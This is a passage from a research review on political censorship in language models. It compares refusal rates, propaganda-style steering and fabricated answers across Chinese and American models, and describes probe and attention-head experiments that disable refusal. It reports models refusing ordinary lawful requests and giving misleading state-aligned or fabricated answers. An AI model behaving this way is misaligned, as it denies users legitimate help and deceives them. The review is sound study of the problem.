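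Refusals also complicate the results. The original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, while the replication left out any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so their remaining answers cover rather different sets of questions. The original team also ran the replication itself. Its members declare several ties to AI companies, including Messing's shares in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft and a job at Google DeepMind taken after *Nature* accepted the paper.

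### The same language in two scripts

Chinese and English answers could differ because of translation or the many other differences between the two languages. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, reduced this problem by comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which let them ask a question with the same words and grammar in both scripts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones, and text from Taiwan and Hong Kong has faced much less censorship. The researchers also found that Common Crawl, the huge web archive from which CulturaX and many other training collections derive, contains pages from 325 of 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules.

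Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model to "tell me about" 582 keywords censored in China, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, ten times each. As a control, they also asked about 491 ordinary nouns. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs described festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its Traditional Chinese answer described camps, surveillance and genocide.

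To measure such differences, the researchers trained a classifier to tell Chinese Wikipedia from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that follows the censorship rules. The classifier also correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The researchers also measured how often a model refused, how opinionated its answers were, and how closely it linked the subjects with positive or negative adjectives.

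The results are mixed. When the question was in Chinese, only GPT-4o showed a difference on all four measures. The classifier found more censored-looking text in Simplified Chinese for four of the seven models. For the two Claude models, it labelled almost no Simplified answers as censored but a substantial share of the Traditional ones, the opposite of the prediction. Six models refused at different rates in the two scripts, and most of them refused more often in Traditional Chinese. The researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias.

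The control questions weaken the findings further. The three measures other than refusals produced 11 positive results for questions in Chinese. In five of those cases, the same model also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, which nobody censors. The researchers also did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences, or the different amounts of text in each script, could explain some of their results. Their study supports the idea that censored text affects Western models, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with Llama 2.

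### Recognising a topic and deciding what to do about it

Post-training can give a model a political slant without removing any facts from it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides this process into recognising that a question is sensitive, choosing a type of response, and writing it. The second step, which the paper calls routing, determines whether the user gets a refusal, the party line or a straight answer.

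To study whether a model recognizes sensitive questions, Frank used linear probes. As a model processes a question, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and labels the question sensitive if the sum, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …, exceeds a threshold. The probe learns its weights from questions with known labels. If it then labels new questions correctly, the model's internal numbers must contain information about whether a question is sensitive.

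The probes learned from 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and 24 similar questions on other subjects. They sorted all 48 correctly at every layer tested in nine open-weight models. This doesn't prove that the models have a built-in detector for Chinese politics, because probes in Qwen3-8B separated food from technology just as well, and reached 100% even when Frank assigned the labels at random. With thousands of numbers and only 48 questions, some set of weights will almost always fit the labels, even if the labels are meaningless.

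A harder test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on a sixth. Probes with random labels then fell to about 50%, while those with the true labels scored between 93.8% and 100% at the best layer of each of eight models. These models have a general representation of politically sensitive Chinese subjects, but so does Phi-4-mini, from the American company Microsoft, where the probe scored 99%. A model must represent a subject to produce a sensible answer about it, so this representation is not evidence of a filter.

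The four models in the table responded differently to the same sensitive questions in Chinese, although probes worked well in all of them. Human reviewers classified 32 responses per model, and a response could fall into several categories.

| Model (developer) | Probe accuracy on an unseen subject | Accurate | Party propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
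| DeepSeek-R1, 7B distilled version (DeepSeek) | 93.8% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 94.8% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 99.0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that refused none of the English questions and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones, even though probes detect sensitive subjects in it. Frank takes this to mean that Yi detects the subjects but never learned to act on them. That conclusion goes too far, because it relies on refusals. Yi might have been repeating the party line instead of refusing, and the paper gives no steering score for it.

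### What happened when the learned step was disabled

If a model learns a separate step that leads it from recognizing a sensitive question to censoring the answer, disrupting that step should change the answers while leaving the facts available. Frank tested four models by suppressing the internal signal that distinguishes sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and the models stopped refusing. Suppressing unrelated signals, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. But the effect depended heavily on how the signal was defined. A signal based on Tiananmen questions eliminated refusals on that subject, while one that combined eight subjects only reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from 23.6% to about 18%.

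In three of the models (GLM-4-9B, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini), most answers remained accurate or partly accurate after the change, and none substituted a different event. Across the three models, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 of 32, while evasive answers fell from six to four. This is reasonable evidence that the models' knowledge does not depend on the signal. It is only weak evidence that the signal had been hiding much of that knowledge, although the paper presents the result as censorship lifting to reveal the facts underneath.

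Qwen3-8B reacted very differently, replacing its refusals with mostly false answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were incoherent and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events together with the signal that they are sensitive, so damaging one damages the other. The incoherent answers suggest that some of the errors may instead reflect how strong the intervention was.

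GLM-Z1-9B, also from Zhipu, provides simpler and better evidence that a model can withhold what it has learned. In English, it gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions, including the most provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The facts are clearly in the weights, and the language of the question affects whether the user gets them.

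*How Alignment Routes* (2026), a second paper by Frank, looks for the components that make a model refuse a question after recognizing it as sensitive, focusing on attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. In three models, Frank swapped the activity of individual heads between a sensitive question and a matched harmless one and measured how the model's expected answer changed. In each model, one head in the middle layers appeared to act as a trigger, and several later heads strengthened its signal. Switching off the trigger weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

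The trigger is only a small part of the mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, swapping it changed the measured gap between the two kinds of question by about 1%. Human volunteers also checked Phi-4-mini's responses to 33 harmful requests that a normal safety filter should refuse. The model refused all 33 before any change and 32 without the trigger, but only 8 when Frank disabled ten heads across several layers. Refusal therefore depends on many components. The paper also covers political questions, but this test used only harmful requests in Phi-4-mini, so it does not show that political refusals in Qwen respond the same way. Frank funded the work personally before joining the company MACE AI.

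Political filters seem to be distinct from ordinary safety training. In four of the five models Frank compared, the internal signal for sensitive politics was almost unrelated to the one for harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of no more than about 0.07 in most layers. In GLM-4-9B, the similarity reached 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set, so the result for that model depends on the choice of questions.

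### From refusing to steering

A developer can change a model's learned response without making the model more open. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to four Qwen models released over about 17 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model scored each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Questions refused, of 16 | Average steering score |
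|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then fell to zero, while steering increased to the top of the scale. A test that counted only refusals would rate the 2026 models as the least censored of the four. The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 killing of students by soldiers at Kent State University in Ohio, so they do not treat all state violence this way.

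The exact scores may be unreliable because they come from only 16 questions and a single automatic judge, Gemini, which tends to label answers as politically evasive when people do not. In another part of the study, it labelled 43 answers as evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Two of the Qwen3.5-9B answers were short stock replies that Gemini classed as close to refusals. Still, the move away from refusing is what one would expect from the Chinese standard's limit on refusals.

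### Telling the two routes apart

If one model answers the same question differently in two languages, its weights haven't changed, so the difference must come from something it learned separately for each language. The source could be the pretraining text, or it could be post-training, where developers may use different examples and raters for each language. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the pretraining text is more likely. Neither company has an obvious reason to teach a model to favour the Chinese government only in Chinese, and post-training would explain the cross-national pattern only if they had done something similar for Turkmenistan and Vietnam.

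The same comparison reveals much less about a Chinese developer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found more censorship when the questions were in Chinese, but the text available in Chinese and the rules for Chinese services both make that more likely. English answers are more informative because the English-language web contains a lot of criticism of the Chinese government, so ordinary web text is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro repeats party slogans in English. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older DeepSeek-R1, which was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions. Post-training is the obvious candidate, although a developer could also produce this result by selecting its pretraining text very carefully.

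Differences between Chinese companies' models also suggest that developers' decisions affect slant. Frank asked 46 models 32 sensitive questions about China and 32 parallel questions about other countries, and got usable results from 38. Baidu's Ernie censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than the others, while the gap was 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and zero for a model from MiniMax. These companies work under the same national rules and can collect the same Chinese web pages. Frank's first version of the test, with only eight questions, gave Kimi-K2 a gap of 88 points, which shows how unreliable small tests are.

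A sudden change in behaviour between versions also suggests post-training, because web text accumulates slowly while a company can change its post-training within weeks. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, for example, altered the model's political answers. The Qwen results also fit this explanation, but a new generation of models usually has new pretraining text too, and the Qwen models differ in size.

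The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between GLM-4-9B and GLM-Z1-9B, which Frank describes as having the same architecture but different post-training. On the sensitive questions in Chinese, GLM-4-9B had a steering score of 1.08 and GLM-Z1-9B had 3.75. If both started from the same pretraining, post-training accounts for the difference. But Zhipu's post-training was meant to improve reasoning, and the comparison cannot show whether the company added political examples or the slant was a side effect.

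A full test would need four models that differ only in whether their pretraining text includes state media and whether their post-training includes political examples. Let *y*₀₀ be the slant of the model with neither, *y*₁₀ the slant with state media only, *y*₀₁ the slant with political examples only, and *y*₁₁ the slant with both. The effect of state media alone is *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀, and the effect of political examples alone is *y*₀₁ − *y*₀₀. The interaction, *y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₁ + *y*₀₀, measures whether the two reinforce or weaken each other. They might reinforce each other, for example, if post-training needs fewer examples to teach a model the official account when its pretraining text already repeated that account thousands of times.

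None of these studies separates the effects of the training text from those of post-training. Waight and colleagues varied the text but kept the post-training the same, and they trained an existing model further on the text because training many large models from scratch costs too much. Frank intervened in finished models, which can show that a component influences an answer but cannot show at which stage of training the model acquired that component. Chinese rules make the separation harder still because they restrict both the training text and the model's answers, so a company that follows them changes both at once.

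If a developer publishes versions of a model from before and after post-training, model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, could help narrow down where a slant came from. A slant that appears only in the later version must come from post-training. If the earlier version already has it, the source could be the text that people happened to publish or the developer's decisions about which text to keep.

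## Which political requests are refused or answered falsely

Frank's experiments on how models refuse used a few dozen questions each. Finding out which subjects models refuse requires comparing models from several countries on a longer list of questions. Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University did this in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026).

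### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023. Each asks the model to "tell me about" a subject, such as a dissident, a protest, a law or a newspaper. The subjects come from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before blocking the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Most of these subjects are ones the state is known to suppress, so the refusal rates do not show how often a model refuses questions in ordinary use.

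The researchers asked each of nine models the full list in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order every time. Ernie Bot completed fewer. They used the companies' APIs instead of the public chat pages. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human judgement more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, with lengths rounded.

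| Model (year tested) | Refused | Average length, in characters | Length without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 170 | 340 | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 270 | 400 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 180 | 250 | 18% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 420 | 450 | 9% |
| Llama 2, two versions (2023) | 1.3% and 2.8% | 320 | 320 | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2% | 380 | 390 | 10% |
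| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 510 | 510 | 6% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | About 0% | 980 | 980 | 8% |

Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, refused more than three times as often as any model from outside China. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic minorities, protests and associations, and religion. It rarely refused questions about leaders, policies and historical events. The other Chinese models followed a similar order.

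Answer length is weaker evidence. Refusals are short, so a model that refuses often will have a low average length. Chinese models still wrote less on average after the researchers removed refusals, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o, whose answers were more than twice as long as any Chinese model's. DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4, and ChatGLM wrote more.

Models can also refuse questions that do not seem political. DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing. They suggest the cause may be a nearby rock inscription praising Mao, but this is a single example and they did not test the explanation.

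### Three kinds of false answer

Pan and Xu call an answer completely inaccurate if it lacks the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, must mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. They sorted the failures into three kinds.

In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, then added that everyone must obey the law and protect social stability. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the central fact. When asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall.

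A fabricated answer replaces facts with false claims. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule and won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison. One Chinese model described him as "a Japanese scientist" known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt that description.

All language models make mistakes, so a false answer is not necessarily censorship. The GPT models, which were not subject to Chinese rules, gave completely inaccurate answers about 6% to 11% of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM fell within that range, and only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot clearly exceeded it. Pan and Xu acknowledge that even for those two, the figures cannot distinguish learned evasion from guesses based on little information about the subject. Their automatic scoring also agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so differences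 of a few percentage points mean little.

### Could something other than regulation explain the gap?

A Chinese model might refuse more political requests because it was trained on Chinese text, because its customers want different things, or because its developer had less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested these explanations by varying the language and subject of the questions.

The models refused less in English than in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese training text were the whole cause, Chinese models should behave much more like American ones when questioned in English. The language of the training text is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though the developer's selection of text could still matter.

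The researchers also picked out 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people in China can discuss within limits or that have a well-publicised official account. The subjects include Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the law on charities and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was considerably smaller on these questions. A model that was weak, or that its developer had tuned for different customers, should have done about as badly on them as on the rest. DeepSeek's answers to these questions averaged about 590 characters, slightly longer than GPT-3.5's.

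This is good evidence against general weakness. It is less decisive about training text, because the researchers checked that information on each of the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, China's largest search engine, and a Chinese developer can also find plenty of text on such subjects. But a shortage of text would more naturally lead to wrong answers than to apologies, so it does not easily explain the refusals.

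The version of ChatGLM in the study was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This difference may also reflect the influence of the regulation, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its origins in academic research may have made its developers less cautious.

Pan and Xu therefore do not claim to have proved that regulation causes the refusals. Companies were not randomly assigned to countries, and the study did not follow one model through a change in the law. Each rival explanation could still account for part of the gap. Pan and Xu also used only one wording for each question. They called Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist", for example, which may provoke more refusals than calling him an artist. Both own shares in American technology companies, including Google and Nvidia for Pan and Microsoft for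 Xu, and state that these did not influence the work.

### The collective-action theory of Chinese censorship

A high refusal rate does not show what a censor is trying to prevent. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, compared two theories of what censors target on Chinese social media. The "state critique" theory is that they remove posts that criticise the government. The "collective action potential" theory is that they remove posts about events that could bring people together outside the government's control, whether the posts praise the government or attack it.

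The researchers collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. They looked for sudden bursts of discussion in 85 topic areas and identified the event behind each one. During three events linked to collective action (the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou), censors deleted about 80% of posts that took a side, whether they supported or criticized the government. On three policy topics that had not led people to gather, including the one-child policy, censors deleted about 10% of supportive posts and about the same share of critical ones.

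For example, censors left up an attack on the one-child policy as "brutal", but removed a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's housing policy. They also removed rumours that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they always removed.

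An authoritarian government can benefit from tolerating criticism, because its leaders can learn from angry posts which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. Protests are more dangerous to the government because news of one can encourage the next. Joining a protest is risky when few others will, so people look for signs of what others intend to do.

The 2011 study could only observe posts that websites had published. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) tested the theory by experiment in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, assigning the subjects and viewpoints at random. Writing about a collective-action event instead of another current event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference. Posts about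 the large protests of 1 July 2013 in Hong Kong, outside the mainland, were not clearly more likely to be censored than posts about ordinary news.

The theory has been influential, but not all scholars accept it. Some hold that the party suppresses news that directly threatens its legitimacy, and *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examined the 2013 finding. The evidence is also more than a decade old and concerns public posts, whereas a chatbot helps or refuses one person in private. If developers have carried the same priorities over to chatbots, their models should be most reluctant to help people organise, especially in China, and more willing to help them express an opinion.

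### No reliable overall difference by country of origin

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested these predictions on ten newer models. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The other two were small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

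The broadest prediction is that Chinese models single out politics, refusing political requests more than American models do even after allowing for how cautious each group is in general. The researchers paired 58 requests for help with abuses of power, such as manipulating an election or staging a coup, with 58 equally severe requests that had nothing to do with politics, such as breaking into computers. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models 64.7%. For the other requests, the figures were 100% and 94.3%. The extra political gap is therefore

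(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 percentage points.

This gap could easily be due to chance. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 17 (24%) produce a gap at least this large. The result also depends on which American models are compared. Gemini refused only 20.7% of the political requests and GPT-4o 60.3%. Without those two, the gap falls to −0.9 points. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7% of the political requests, more than DeepSeek or Qwen3.8 Max. Counting Qwen2.5-7B as a fifth Chinese model gives a gap of 13.1 points, which could also be due to chance.

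Liu and colleagues found no reliable evidence that Chinese models as a group single out politics more than American ones. They tested only eight models, so they could have missed a real difference. They could also have overstated one, because the Chinese models refused every non-political request, and greater caution could not have raised that refusal rate any further.

This null result is compatible with the large gap that Pan and Xu found, because the requests were so different. Many developers, whatever country they work in, would want a model to refuse to help stage a coup, but few outside China would want it to refuse to explain who Liu Xiaobo was. Anyone who claims that "Chinese models refuse more political requests" therefore needs to specify which requests and which models they mean.

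### The same request with different place names

Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this difficulty, because the model's general caution stays the same while one detail of the request changes. Liu and colleagues wrote requests from "an ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, such as pensions, election procedures and rules for online speech. In one, the citizen wants help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan over the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. Two other versions are identical except that one names Lyon, Marseille and the French government, and the other names the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale and refers only to "the government".

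The requests also either supported or opposed each policy, and asked for help either organising people or writing an opinion piece alone. That makes 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 political requests per model. The table gives the share refused in English.

| Models | China | Another country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
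| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Naming China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Their refusal rates were similar for foreign and invented places, which suggests that mentioning a real place did not trigger the refusals. The increase appeared in all four Chinese models, ranging from 38 points for Doubao to 79 points for DeepSeek. Doubao also refused 61.1% of the requests about other countries. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in China.

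Two AI reviewers labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. People then checked a sample of 480 replies without seeing those labels. They found refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for other countries, so the gap does not depend on the automatic scoring.

The American models were also more cautious about China, and nearly all their refusals concerned organising. The published figures imply that they refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition to a policy there, and almost none elsewhere. The study does not establish why. Chinese state media in the models' training text may have contributed. A simpler possibility is that the models refuse because organising in China could get the user arrested.

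That possibility also complicates the result for Chinese models. The foreign countries in the experiment were all democracies, where a lawful strike or petition is fairly safe, so the comparison changes both the country and the danger to the organiser. Requests set in Vietnam or Belarus would help separate the two. But concern for the user probably does not explain the whole effect, since the American models had the same information about China and refused far less.

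The results also do not show whether refusals come from the models themselves or from filters in the companies' services. The researchers counted blocks by a company's service filter as refusals, so some of the 86.1% may come from those blocks. The open-weight models, which have no such filter once downloaded, showed a smaller gap of about 15 points, but that figure averages a Chinese model with an American one.

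### Organising people and expressing an opinion

The requests to organise covered six kinds of action, including petitions, boycotts and public meetings, and all specified that the action would be lawful and non-violent. The matching opinion requests asked for help researching and writing for local newspapers. Averaged over the three kinds of place, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion.

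| Request | Supports the government's policy | Opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organise people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The Chinese models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it. The collective-action theory predicts this result. It is difficult to explain as simple loyalty to the party, since a filter aimed only at dissent would have little reason to block a rally for the government.

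To test whether the models also resisted requests to organise non-political events, the researchers added 12 harmless requests about community activities such as charity book drives and tree planting, half asking for help organising an event and half for help writing about one. The refusal rate was only 8 points higher for organising than for writing, compared with 27 points higher for political requests. But 12 requests and four models are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the stricter of the study's two statistical checks did not rule out chance.

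The effect also varied widely between companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen3.8 Max and 19 for Kimi. It made almost no difference for DeepSeek (−2 points), although DeepSeek reacted more strongly than any other model to the mention of China. The theory therefore describes three of the four Chinese models well. Organising also raised refusals by about 14 points for the American models, so some reluctance to help people organise is not unique to China.

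The models also treat criticism differently than the theory predicts. King and colleagues found that criticism made no difference to human censors, but opposing the government raised the Chinese models' refusals by 15 points. The models refused 42% of requests to write criticism that involved nobody else. Developers' incentives may explain this, because a company that fears a penalty gains nothing from complaints that inform the government. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but cannot separate the effect of incentives from the effects of the training text or general safety training.

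### Whether the models can tell the difference

The models may refuse harmless criticism because they mistake it for a call to protest. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, but asked only whether each request involved organising people. A model that could not tell criticism from a call to protest would do badly on this test.

DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the political requests that involved no organising and 99.8% of those that did. They also labelled every community activity correctly, so they were not simply treating politics as organising. An inability to tell whether a request involves organising therefore cannot explain most of their refusals of criticism.

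These three models refused 20.6% of the requests that they had themselves labelled as not organising when asked to carry them out. DeepSeek refused 35.1%, Qwen3.8 Max 17.6% and Kimi 7.9%. This comparison is provisional because the models labelled the requests in Chinese but were asked to carry them out in English.

Doubao, by contrast, refused 61 of 72 times when the request concerned organising in China. (The researchers asked for each label twice, in different wordings.) It refused only once across all the other political requests, and it labelled the community activities without difficulty, including those set in the same Chinese cities. Because Doubao so rarely classified the most sensitive requests, the test cannot show whether it can tell them apart.

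When the researchers repeated the main experiment in Chinese, asking for help with organising still raised refusals by about 29 points, but the effect of naming China instead of another country fell from 62 points to 18. Part of the reason is that the models more often gave evasive or heavily qualified answers, which a count of refusals misses. These rose from 2% of replies to political requests in English to 23% in Chinese. Counting them as failures to help raises the effect of naming China to 32 points, still about half its size in English.

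## Answers that steer without refusing

A chatbot can answer every question and still leave the user with only the official account. Chinese media have long worked this way. After the 1989 killings, the Communist Party adopted a policy of "public opinion guidance", which covers the facts and phrases outlets promote as well as those they suppress. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) argues that Chinese models now follow the same approach, and that looking only for refusals misses it.

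### Hard and soft propaganda

In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues sort slanted answers into two kinds. One kind, hard propaganda, is a short, firm statement of the Chinese government's position in the language of its diplomats. It usually lacks the headings and lists of a normal chatbot answer, and it dismisses any other view as illegitimate. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, how to support Taiwan's democracy movement online, it gave no advice on organising. It replied instead that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times", that attempts to split the country were "impermissible", and that people on both sides should work for "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation".

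Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary answer, but the model puts favourable material first, gives criticism little space, or presents critics as biased. When the China Media Project asked Alibaba's Qwen3 about China's international reputation, the model listed renewable energy, infrastructure projects abroad and poverty reduction, and concluded that the world increasingly viewed China positively. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that views of China were broadly negative, though improving, so a reader could confirm every achievement on Qwen3's list and still be wrong about China's reputation. The older Qwen2.5-7B did mention criticism, but only under one heading and between sentences giving China's response.

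The researchers also tried to find out what rules Qwen3 was following. They used thought token forcing, a technique in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's reasoning. In those words, they told the model to recall its fine-tuning about China and list what every answer must do. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as staying positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, it listed neutrality and objectivity instead.

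The forced opening assumes that rules exist, and a model will usually continue a list that someone has started, so these lists can't be treated as leaked instructions. The comparison between countries is better evidence, because nearly the same opening produced different rules and the rules for China matched the answer that users see. The China Media Project says the method is still being tested. *Guided Intelligence* is a qualitative study by specialists in Chinese media, so it is better evidence that these tactics exist than of how common they are.

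### DeepSeek's change between January and May 2025

SpeechMap, a non-profit that tests what chatbots will discuss, put 50 questions that are sensitive in China to several Chinese models in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model then classified each answer as complete, evasive or denied, where "complete" meant that it contained enough information to address the question. According to the China Media Project, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese. The figure fell to 30% for the original R1 in January 2025 and to 2%, a single question, for R1-0528 in May. Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasive, and many of these consisted of stock Communist Party phrases.

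The original R1 described China's disputes in the South China Sea in detail while nudging the reader towards the official view. The later R1-0528 began by declaring China's claims well grounded in history and law, then praised the country's peaceful conduct. DeepSeek's propaganda on such subjects had become more overt, so steering does not always become subtler as models improve.

The change mostly affected answers in Chinese. When the China Media Project asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, R1-0528 explained them. When asked in Chinese, it replied that China does not comment on American domestic affairs. Its English answers to SpeechMap's questions were slightly more open than the original R1's. But both versions claimed in English that Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs, belongs to China.

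Both versions of R1 were built from V3, so the change probably came from post-training. The China Media Project attributes it to official attention. DeepSeek's founder met the Chinese premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of February 72 local governments were adapting the company's model. The timing supports this explanation but does not show that anyone ordered the change. If DeepSeek hoped to sell more models to government offices, it would have had its own reason to make them safer for officials to use.

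SpeechMap's categories also don't show whether a complete answer is slanted, so the 52% for V3 is not the share of answers that were fair.

### Images, and four generations of Qwen

Yang, Liu and colleagues measured refusal and slant separately in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). They asked nine open-weight vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, to describe 200 politically sensitive or related images in Chinese and in English. The images included the photograph of "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in June 1989. Seven of the models were Chinese, and the other two were Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.2. With some further tests, the study produced 21,708 answers.

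Claude Opus 4.7 judged every answer against a list of facts that the researchers had written for each image. An answer was "state-aligned" if it promoted the government's narrative over the documented record. An answer that agreed with an official position did not count if it was faithful to the facts, which makes this standard fairer than one based on how closely answers match Beijing's views. But the researchers also instructed the judge that a hedged or "balanced" answer could still be state-aligned, which left it much discretion.

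To check Claude's labels, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label all the answers again and three human experts label 200 of them. The experts agreed closely on which answers were refusals (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which were state-aligned (0.39). When Claude called an answer state-aligned, most of the experts agreed 86% of the time, but Claude found only 44% of the answers that most of them called state-aligned. The rates below are therefore probably too low, though the experts disagreed too often to establish by how much.

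| Model | Refused | State-aligned | Median length of answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Slanted answers became about seven times as common over four generations, while refusals roughly halved. Frank's small test of Qwen's text answers showed a similar trend, but each row here is based on a larger sample of 2,412 answers. The models differ in size and design, and longer answers leave more room for a slanted phrase. Length cannot explain the whole increase, since Qwen3.5-9B wrote slightly shorter answers than Qwen3-VL-8B but slanted them more often.

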